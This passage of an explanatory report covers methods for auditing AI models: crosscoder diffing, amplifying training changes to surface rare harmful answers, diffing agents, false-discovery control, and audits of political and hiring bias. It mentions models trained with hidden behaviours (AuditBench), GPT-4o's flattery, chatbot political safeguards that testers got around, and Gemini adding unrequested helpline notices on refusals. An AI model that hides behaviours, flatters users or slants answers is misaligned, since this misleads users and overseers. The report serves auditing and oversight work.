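| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B | Asserts that the United States is superior | No notable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts to write out song lyrics, but mostly invents them |

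For the first two features, Claude Opus 4.1 also rated steered answers to 30 prompts. Steering had a strong effect in the model that had the feature and almost none in the other.

The evidence is strongest for the Chinese Communist Party and copyright features, because weakening them removed something the models normally do. The Llama result is weaker because strengthening a feature shows only that it can produce a behaviour, not that it does so in ordinary use. Llama's unsteered answer in the published example was also balanced. To find out whether the unsteered model leans that way, a developer would need to ask it political questions.

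The DeepSeek model had a Communist Party feature too, which Anthropic presents as a replication. But DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so it isn't an independent case. Anthropic's page also gives this feature as an example of an "unknown unknown", although Jiralerspong and Bricken expected it because of earlier research on censorship in Chinese models. The copyright feature is a better example, since they hadn't known about that difference in advance.

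Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In tests on artificial data, where the right answer was known, the divided dictionary found more of the concepts unique to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because an auditor can discard them but can't investigate a feature the tool never found.

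Qwen's feature is also "exclusive" only in a narrow sense. Llama knows about the Chinese Communist Party, but doesn't represent alignment with it in a corresponding way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, warns that training can change how a model represents a concept it already had, and that dictionary methods can't distinguish this from a new concept. The survey therefore treats such features as hypotheses that need further testing.

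The results vary somewhat between runs. Across five crosscoders with different random seeds or dictionary divisions, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three, so an auditor who trained just one crosscoder could easily miss them.

Collecting the activations for each pair of models took three high-end graphics processors about a day, and training a crosscoder took one processor another day. Each experiment required about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1, and these queries probably cost more than the training. The largest model had 20 billion parameters, and Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet tried the method on frontier models. Anthropic suggests that diffing might have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update before release, but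 nobody has tested this.

### Amplifying what training changed

Comparing answers will usually miss a habit that appears in one of every 10,000. A developer who has copies of the model from before and after a round of training can make such habits more common by exaggerating the effect of the training. The training may have measurably shifted the probabilities of individual tokens even if the habit hardly ever appears in the text. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), these small shifts can reveal what a model was trained on even when it is processing unrelated text.

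Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a score called a *logit*, which the software converts into a probability. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by an interpretability company in 2025, proposes the formula

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

where $z$ is a token's logit and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the amplification. The software draws a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, recalculates both models' scores and repeats. At temperature 1, this means that

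$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{after}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose training raises the probability of a token that begins a harmful answer from 0.1% to 1%. With $\alpha = 1$, amplification multiplies that probability by roughly ten again, to about 9% after rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 100%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it only doubles, to about 2%. But the effect can compound from token to token. If eight tokens in a row each become twice as likely, the whole sequence becomes 256 times as likely.

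Goodfire tried this on a small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model ordinarily gave a harmful answer about 1 time in 10,000. With amplification at $\alpha = 0.3$, it gave one 1 time in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers but only about 90 amplified ones.

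During training, amplification can also give early warning of changes that ordinary sampling can't yet detect. Before a round of reinforcement learning, a small OLMo model refused a request to say something hurtful in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards, it complied once in every 100 attempts. When 5% of the training was complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in every 25. This result comes from a single prompt, and the hurtful answers were mostly mild insults about a birthday party.

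As Goodfire points out, the method overstates how common a behaviour is. The figure of 1 in 30 is for the amplified model, which users will never use. Amplification can also produce behaviour that the real model would practically never show, because it extrapolates the training further in the same direction. If $\alpha$ is too high, the text stops making sense. A tester should therefore treat an amplified answer as a lead, then look for the same behaviour in the unamplified model with prompts designed to bring it out.

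A developer also can't rank two rounds of training by amplifying both with the same $\alpha$ and counting the bad answers. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that the same $\alpha$ produces a different shift for each round. For the OLMo experiment, Goodfire used an $\alpha$ of 20 because so little training had produced only tiny differences.

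The formula also needs both models' scores for the same set of tokens, so it suits two versions of one model better than two rival products. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a partial workaround. Its version of amplification also worked without the earlier model, using a copy of the model being tested, given safety instructions, as the reference.

### Agents that question both models

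A search with a fixed set of prompts can find a difference only if those prompts trigger it. An AI agent can instead write its own prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a simple agent of this kind. It starts from an ordinary request, such as a question about the capital of Australia, and has up to ten turns to send prompts to both models. It can ask for up to five answers from each model at a time.

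The agent's instructions tell it to start by assuming that the two models are identical. If it suspects a difference, it must test that suspicion on other prompts and look for cases that contradict it. It must end by reporting either a specific difference and the conditions under which it appears, or that it found none.

Google DeepMind ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models, with a different opening request each time, and got nearly 50 findings per pair. Another model then picked out the most interesting ones.

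- Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused a request about weapons or violence. Gemini 3 Pro did this only when the user mentioned self-harm.
- When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash made every hero male and often used the name "Elias Thorne". Gemini 2.5 Flash used a mixture of men and women with varied names.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to notice missing indentation in some Python code, apparently because it treated a single line break as a space. Gemini 3 Flash noticed it.

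The last of these is a systematic error that an ordinary coding benchmark could easily miss. However, the evidence that the findings are real comes from spot checks rather than a full set of new tests.

To test the agent against a known answer, the researchers gave one copy of a model a secret rule that applied only under certain conditions, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent was better at finding the behaviour than the exact condition. For the French rule, it reported that the model used French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters, which was close enough for full marks. In one run where the rule applied only to prompts with spelling mistakes, it found nothing relevant. None of the 50 opening requests contained a spelling mistake, so the agent would have had to think of adding one.

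The second model helps most with subtle changes, which don't look strange unless there is something to compare them with. When the researchers made a model indent Python code with two spaces instead of four, or write about 10% more than usual, the agent almost always did better than a similar agent that could question only the altered model.

The agent also failed to find the Gemma model's assumption that its user is a woman, even though it could have asked a question that might reveal this, such as what to wear to a wedding. It reported more obvious differences, such as shorter answers and less formatting. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the Gemma model's many side effects. But two successive commercial models can also differ in many obvious ways, so a developer could face the same problem. A partial remedy would be to give the agent a list of the differences found in earlier runs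 and tell it to look for others.

### How many findings are false

With only five answers per model, chance can easily look like a difference. If both models show a habit in half their answers, their counts will differ by three or more about 11% of the time, and an agent may check many habits. When Google DeepMind gave its agent two identical models, the rate of false findings was generally low, presumably because the agent had to retest each suspicion on new prompts. The researchers expect this rate to fall further if one agent proposes differences and another checks them.

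Searches without a formal test do much worse. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in a single model's behaviour, such as prompts for which an image generator draws too many cats of one colour. They then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. An estimated 40% to 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the search method. A diffing agent, which compares two models, could make the same mistakes if it reports differences without formally testing them.

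To reduce the false findings, Madras and colleagues ran new queries for every pattern and calculated an *e-value*, which works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the pattern is real. If it isn't, the gambler has at most $1 on average, however long the betting goes on, so a large sum is evidence for the pattern. To keep the expected share of false findings below $\alpha$ (here a limit on errors, not the strength of amplification), with room for $K$ hypotheses, the procedure accepts the $k$ best if the weakest of them has an e-value of at least

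$$\frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

It uses the largest $k$ that meets this condition. With room for 20 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, a single pattern needs an e-value of 200, but five together need only 40 each. This reduced the share of false findings to roughly 10%, but also discarded 36% of the true ones on average.

Part of that loss comes from having to fix $K$ in advance. An agent that allows for 100 hypotheses but tests only 20 faces a threshold five times higher than necessary. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee valid, it limits how much the agent can learn from earlier results when choosing the next test, and stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence is strong enough. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

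### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they require and in how rare a habit they can find.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | False findings | Rarity of what it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts to both models | Answers only | About $0.09 per hypothesis | About 5% or less with a suitable correction | Habits in at least a few percent of answers |
| Crosscoder | Activations of both models | About four processor-days for the first crosscoder, plus 500,000 queries | Most exclusive features are unimportant | Concepts that rarely show in answers, if they are active in the training text |
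| Amplification | Token scores before and after training | A few hundred answers per prompt may be enough | Can create behaviour the real model practically never shows | About 1 in 10,000 answers, or rarer |
| Agent | Answers only | Up to ten turns per run, over many runs | Low for identical models | Rare habits, if the agent thinks of the right prompt |

A habit that appears in one answer in 1,000 would turn up about once in Kempf and colleagues' 1,000 prompts, which isn't enough to form a group. More prompts on the subjects that worry the developer would help, but amplification is much more efficient if the earlier version of the model is available. An outside auditor usually has access only to the answers, so it must rely on the first and last methods.

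More access to a model doesn't guarantee better results. Anthropic's *AuditBench* consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Agents investigating them did best overall with tools that only generated varied prompts, while tools that looked inside the model helped mainly with the easier cases. Some tools produced accurate evidence that the agents ignored or misread. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used the same 56 models to test a technique that isolates the largest change in a model's internal numbers. It worked well on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but hardly helped with those that had learned it from example conversations.

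## Auditing political slant

Model diffing can show that two models discuss taxes or immigration differently, but it can't show which is more balanced, and most political questions have no answer key. An auditor measuring political slant therefore has to choose a standard of balance and a way of scoring answers against it. The same model can look neutral under one choice and strongly partisan under another.

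### Three standards of balance

Under the *equal treatment* standard, a model should serve both sides of a dispute equally well. Under the *public opinion* standard, its answers should be close to what most people in a country think. Under the *factual accuracy* standard, its claims should be true, whichever side they help.

The same answer can pass one of these standards and fail another. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty in a Washington Post test, although Gallup's polls have found for decades that most Americans support it. If such an answer contained only true statements about wrongful convictions and the cost of appeals, it would pass on accuracy. Judged against public opinion, it would fail in the United States but pass in a country where most people oppose the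 death penalty. On equal treatment, a one-sided answer fails if the question was neutral, but passes if the user asked for the case against the death penalty and the model would write an equally good case in favour.

None of the standards is sufficient alone. A model that matches majority opinion can repeat a common factual error, and a factually accurate model can mislead by choosing only the true facts that help one side. A test of equal treatment can reward a model for inventing a second side. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so demanding a conservative argument would mean playing down facts or basic rights.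 The objection is weaker for taxes on the wealthy and single-payer healthcare, both of which GPT-5.5 supported.

A balanced answer can still contain factual errors, which an auditor who checks only whether both candidates get equal space would miss. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

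### Questionnaires and forced choices

The easiest way to look for a slant is to give the model a quiz designed for voters. A study reported in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) used a candidate quiz from the 2022 Danish election and found that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a similar test of seven chatbots. Most had safeguards against taking political positions, but the researchers found these easy to get around, except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

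Quizzes force the model to choose, so a habit that has nothing to do with politics can look like an opinion. Suppose a model picks the first of two options 80% of the time, whatever the options are. It will look 80% left-wing if the quiz always lists the left-wing answer first, and 80% right-wing if the order is swapped. Quizzes that ask whether the model agrees with a statement have a similar problem, because a model that tends to agree will side with whichever party's slogans the quiz contains. The auditor can reorder the options, add a reversed version of each statement, and count only the opinions that stay the same.

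How a test is set up can completely change even the latest models' answers. In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times per race. The prompt gave only the name of the race, asked for one candidate and told the model not to hedge. When the models named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time.

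Those percentages leave out refusals. In the Taiwanese news article *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026), 林 reported that GPT refused 313 times out of 1,437 and Grok 375 times. As a share of all its answers, GPT chose Democrats 75% of the time, and Grok chose Republicans 66% of the time. Convovo then ran a version with web search turned off and the candidates' names and parties in the prompt. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo changed both things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them made Grok refuse.

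Part of the lean may come from what the models found online. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and posts on X appeared for 41%. Local opinion explains little of the lean, since GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

Convovo sent its questions through the interface that programmers use. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Forced choice, like amplification, can therefore reveal a lean that refusals normally hide, but it greatly overstates how often users will encounter that lean.

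### Mirrored prompts

In a *mirrored-prompt* audit, the auditor makes the same request from opposing sides, such as asking for one essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. Neither essay has to be neutral. The auditor compares their quality, so he or she needs no answer key and doesn't have to decide which side is right.

Suppose a grader scores the two answers to pair $i$ as $L_i$ for the left-wing request and $R_i$ for the right-wing one. With $n$ pairs, two different averages are useful:

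$$\text{slant} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (L_i - R_i) \qquad\qquad \text{unevenness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |L_i - R_i|$$

If a model scores 9 and 5 on abortion but 5 and 9 on gun control, its slant is 0 and its unevenness is 4. Reporting only the slant would make this model look balanced, although it treats one side worse on each topic.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an audit with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on three criteria. The main one, even-handedness, is whether both answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The others are whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refuses. The even-handedness score is the share of pairs that pass, so it doesn't show which side a model favours.

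Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic considers the differences among these four very small. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model. Llama 4 refused most often, but only 9% of the time.

The models ran under different conditions. Claude had the standing instructions from Anthropic's chatbot, which by then told it to be balanced on political topics, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic says that such instructions can noticeably change a model's even-handedness, so a company that builds its own product on Claude without them may get a lower score. The test also used single questions, so it can't detect a slant that develops over a long conversation, and most of the questions were about American politics.

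The choice of grader had a smaller effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. AI judges can share a bias, so their higher agreement doesn't mean they were more often right. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a more persuasive case, while Claude failed them. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader interprets "equally helpful".

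### Rating answers to ordinary questions

A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still argue for only one when a user asks a neutral question. To catch this, auditors ask open questions and have people or AI judges rate the answers.

Human ratings measure how slanted an answer seems to readers. In a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and increased users' trust. Perception is a reasonable standard for a company that wants users of all parties to trust its product. But readers with strong views may see an accurate answer as biased, so the result depends on the raters.

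OpenAI uses an AI judge. Its 2025 post *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* criticises multiple-choice tests for covering only a small part of everyday use. OpenAI wrote about 500 open questions instead, covering 100 topics from five perspectives each. On immigration, for example, they range from an angry question about racist border policy, through a neutral one about the border's role in security and the economy, to an angry demand for the army to stop an invasion. The reasoning version of GPT-5 then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

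- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when there are several legitimate ones
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how biased any one model is. Neutral questions produced little bias and angry ones a moderate amount. Angry left-wing questions biased the answers more than angry right-wing ones did, which a test with only neutral questions would have missed.

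OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Most of those responses had nothing to do with politics. If 1% of all responses were political, the estimate would allow up to 1% of the political ones to be biased. A rate of 0.01% would also mean 100,000 biased responses in every billion.

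In June 2026, The Washington Post found much more one-sidedness. It asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The table compares its results with those of Anthropic's audit, which mostly tested earlier models from the same companies.

| Model family | Even-handed on mirrored prompts, 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments, 2026 |
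|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97% (2.5 Pro) | 7% (3.1 Pro) |
| Grok | 96% (4) | 40% (4.3) |
| Claude | 95% (Opus 4.1) | 43% (Opus 4.8) |
| GPT | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Llama | 66% (4 Maverick) | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Arya | not tested | 50% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

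Each model must have given at least 30 answers to produce all these percentages. If each gave exactly 30, Claude and Grok differ by one answer, and the difference between either of them and Arya could easily be due to chance. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, 24 answers against 2, is too large to be easily explained by chance.

The four model families included in both tests rank in the same order, but the differences between them are far larger in the Post's test. Some of this discrepancy may reflect real changes between model versions. Much of it probably arises because the tests define balance differently. Anthropic tested whether a model would help both sides, while the Post tested whether it mentioned both sides without being told to.

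The models seem to mostly share a left-leaning slant. Even Arya, which the social network Gab markets as a conservative model, gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned its slant from the same data as its competitors or from their outputs. On transgender rights, however, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with the public position of its owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention, but the only evidence it offers is that Grok's arguments match Musk's position.

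Grok 4.3 leaned left on the Post's questions about issues, while Grok 4.7 overwhelmingly chose Republicans in Convovo's test. Both the versions and the tasks differed, so a single left–right score for "Grok" would obscure these differences. Arguing about a policy depends mostly on what a model learned in training, while choosing a candidate with web search also depends on what the search finds.

Gemini's ranking also depends on the test. The company Vetto runs a benchmark in which simulated users with various political views put sustained pressure on a model, and a panel of four models judges whether its position holds and whether it avoids endorsing the user's view. Grok 4.3 ranked first of five models, passing 72% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Post's test, ranked last with 30%. A model may present both sides to a neutral user but still give way to one who keeps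 arguing.

### Answers that depend on the user

ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Most audits miss the effect of this history because they send each question through the API or a new account. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University instead tested what people see in their own accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports the project's preliminary results from 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, states with competitive Senate races. The audit ran from October 31 to November 3, the last days before the midterm elections.

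Participants first described their politics to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then submitted each question four times from the participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the effect of tariffs, local election news and voting advice, such as which Senate candidate in Texas to choose if the cost of living matters most. Participants read the answers before sharing them and could hide personal details.

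Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from chance. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the ratings with memory on, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the ratings with it off, the effect for one question is

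$$M = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j}|P_i - T_j| \;-\; \frac{|P_1 - P_2| + |T_1 - T_2|}{2}$$

The first term is the average gap between answers from different settings, and the second is the average gap between answers from the same setting. For example, if the ratings are +1 and +1 with memory and 0 and −1 without it, the gaps average 1.5 between settings and 0.5 within them, so the effect is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The effect is half the energy distance that Stability Monitor uses to detect changes in a model.

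The effect averaged 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and was largest for questions about news. Memory also shifted answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The evidence for this direction (p < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence that memory has some effect (p < 0.001).

The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on, though given the sample size the true rate could be as high as about 1.3%. The researchers also found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and think the slant comes mainly from what the answers emphasise. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, a short Nieman Lab item on the audit, notes that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. In the same week, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming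 political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates. NPR's report covers chatbots in general, so the two findings can both be right.

Individual answers can move much further than the average. A Republican who asked about Ohio's Senate race, and cared most about drug prices, got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and −3 with it on, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, and some of the movement may be due to chance.

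A test from a blank account can't detect this slant, however many questions it includes, because the account has no history for the model to use. An auditor who tests many real accounts has to calculate the shift separately for each party, because an overall average can hide it. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, shifts of 0.10 standard deviations in opposite directions average to zero, even though the two groups' answers have moved 0.20 standard deviations apart.

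The audit may also underestimate how much answers differ between users. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data, so the baseline user isn't completely anonymous. Bias in the AI judges is a smaller concern, because a judge with a consistent slant would apply it to all four answers, and most of it would cancel out. But an answer could still reveal to the judge that memory was on, for example by mentioning the user's job.

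Before release, no users have a history with the new model, but a developer can create artificial ones. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) studied ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions with three invented users, two with political views and one neutral. A developer would need many more users, and about 1,600 independent answers in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.10 standard deviations. Repeating each artificial user's questions with memory on and off, as the Princeton project did, should reduce that number.

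### Who tests whom

Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can audit a model before release, and each developer chooses its own definition of balance.

| Tester | Models | Method | What counts as slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own | Open questions from five perspectives | Departing from OpenAI's own rules on objectivity |
| Anthropic | Its own and four competitors' | Mirrored prompts | Helping one side more than the other |
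| The Washington Post | Six companies' | Open questions | Giving only one side's arguments |
| Convovo | GPT and Grok | Forced choice of candidate | Choosing one party more often |
| Princeton | ChatGPT in users' accounts | Same questions with memory on and off | Changing with the user |
| US government | Chinese models, with American ones for comparison | Open questions about China | Repeating the Chinese government's claims |

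OpenAI and Anthropic both used their own models as the main judge. Anthropic's audit is easier to check because it includes competitors and a second judge, and because the company published its prompts and grading instructions. Anthropic's own models didn't come first. The company has reported some assessment of political bias for each of its models since February 2025, while outsiders such as the Post and Princeton test models that millions of people already use. *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026) describes another outside effort, an MIT dashboard that tracked popular chatbots' answers about the midterms in real time. Continuous tracking can catch a slant that appears when a company updates its model or standing instructions.

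President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test consisted of 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. On one of the question sets, DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

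CAISI later used a larger set of questions to test Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI scored each answer by the percentage of the Party's talking points that it agreed with. The average score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. An auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of the slant.

Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in Nature found evidence that Chinese state media gets into AI models' training data and can influence their answers about China. Some of the slant in Chinese models may therefore come from the available Chinese text, and comparing them with American models in the same language helps show how much the developer's choices add.

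CAISI's score measures how closely a model's answers match one government's claims, not whether they are balanced. A model that repeated the American government's talking points on every question could score zero. A mirrored version of the test would score the same models on both governments' claims. CAISI also has an interest in the result, since the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and anyone can run their own questions on the same models because DeepSeek and Moonshot release them openly.

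Coverage also depends on what the government wants to know at the time. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* describes a government memo on the State and Commerce Departments' effort to test Chinese models with a standard set of questions in both languages. But CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) covers only capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) adds security and safeguards against misuse, but neither includes results on state narratives.

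## Hiring bias and the effect of many employers using similar models

Like most political questions, the choice of which qualified applicant to interview has no correct answer to check against. But a hiring slant is easier to measure than a political one, because a tester can change the group an applicant seems to belong to while keeping the qualifications the same.

### Paired résumé audits

In a *paired audit*, the tester gives a model two versions of the same résumé that differ only in a group marker, such as the name, and compares how often the model chooses each. The estimated bias is the average difference between the two rates, as in a mirrored-prompt audit, and its sign shows which group the model favours. If a model picks a résumé in 8 of 20 runs when the applicant seems old and in 10 of 20 when the applicant seems young, that résumé contributes −10 percentage points to the age bias.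 The résumé's quality cancels out because it's the same in both versions, but the difference within a single pair can still be due to chance, so an audit needs hundreds of pairs.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) audited ten open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, each from a different developer. They wrote ten prompts for each of 76 graduate occupations, and each prompt contained a job advert and two short applicant profiles. The profiles listed a job title, degree, university, graduation year and skills, all based on patterns in real online adverts and career profiles.

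They then made eight versions of one of the two profiles, each combining a typically Black or white, male or female name with a graduation year that implied an age of 22–35 or 45–58. The model had to choose which applicant to interview 20 times per version, with the altered profile first in half of the runs to cancel out any preference for a position. This came to 121,600 answers per model. The age bias is essentially the average rate at which the model chose the four older versions minus the average for the four younger ones, and the race and gender biases are calculated the same way.

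The table shows the biases in percentage points. The last column gives the age bias of the same model after pre-training only.

| Model | Black name | Female name | Older applicant | Older applicant, pre-training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 (Baidu) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Falcon H1 (TII) | 0 | +5 | −2 | −4 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 0 | +4 | −2 | −1 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | +3 | 0 | −13 | −6 |
| Granite 4 (IBM) | +1 | +4 | −10 | 0 |
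| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | +1 | +2 | −6 | −2 |
| Moonlight (Moonshot) | +5 | +1 | −5 | 0 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 (Nvidia) | 0 | +10 | −5 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 (AllenAI) | 0 | +2 | −9 | −5 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | +1 | +2 | −1 | −3 |

All ten finished models chose older applicants less often, though the size of this bias differed greatly between models. The biases by race and gender mostly favoured Black and female applicants.

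Later training made the age bias worse in eight of the ten models, by 3.6 points on average across all ten. AllenAI publishes copies of Olmo from several stages of training, so Bone and colleagues could locate the change in that model. The bias doubled from −5 to −10 points during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers, and hardly changed afterwards. Later training also almost eliminated the biases of about 7 points against Black applicants that Gemma and Granite had after pre-training.

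A graduation year can signal more than age. Because the older and younger versions have the same job title and skills, a model could infer that the older applicant's career has stalled. The audit can't separate that inference from a penalty for age itself, though the older applicant is disadvantaged either way. The profiles were also much shorter than real résumés, and none of the ten models was a leading commercial one.

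### Two kinds of agreement

Models can agree about applicants because they share a bias or because they judge the qualifications alike. To measure shared bias, Bone and colleagues took the rate for each version of a profile, subtracted the rate for the version describing a young white man, and correlated these differences across models. To measure agreement about qualifications, they averaged each profile's rate over all eight versions, which removes the effect of the group markers, and correlated those averages across models.

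Later training increased the average correlation between models' biases by 0.09 and the correlation between their judgements of the profiles by 0.38, so most of the new agreement is about qualifications. Measures of how well a profile matched the advert also explained 16.5% of the variation in the finished models' choices, compared with 9.3% after pre-training alone.

Bone and colleagues conclude that later training makes models better at selecting applicants. They may be right, but they measure a good match by how similar in meaning the words in the profile and the advert are. The applicants were invented, so nobody knows which of them would have done the job well, and the models could instead have converged on the same superficial cues.

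### Applicants whom every employer rejects

The *systemic exclusion rate* is the share of applicants whom every employer rejects. Suppose that 20 employers each interview a random quarter of the applicants, independently of one another. Each employer rejects a given applicant with probability 0.75, so the probability that all of them do is

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3%. If all 20 employers instead interviewed the top quarter of the same ranking, the rate would be 75%.

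Kim and colleagues, who used leaderboard data to measure how often models give the same wrong answers, also ran a hiring simulation. They had 20 models from five companies rate 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each simulated employer interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. With 20 employers using these models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, roughly the share that five or six employers choosing independently would have excluded.

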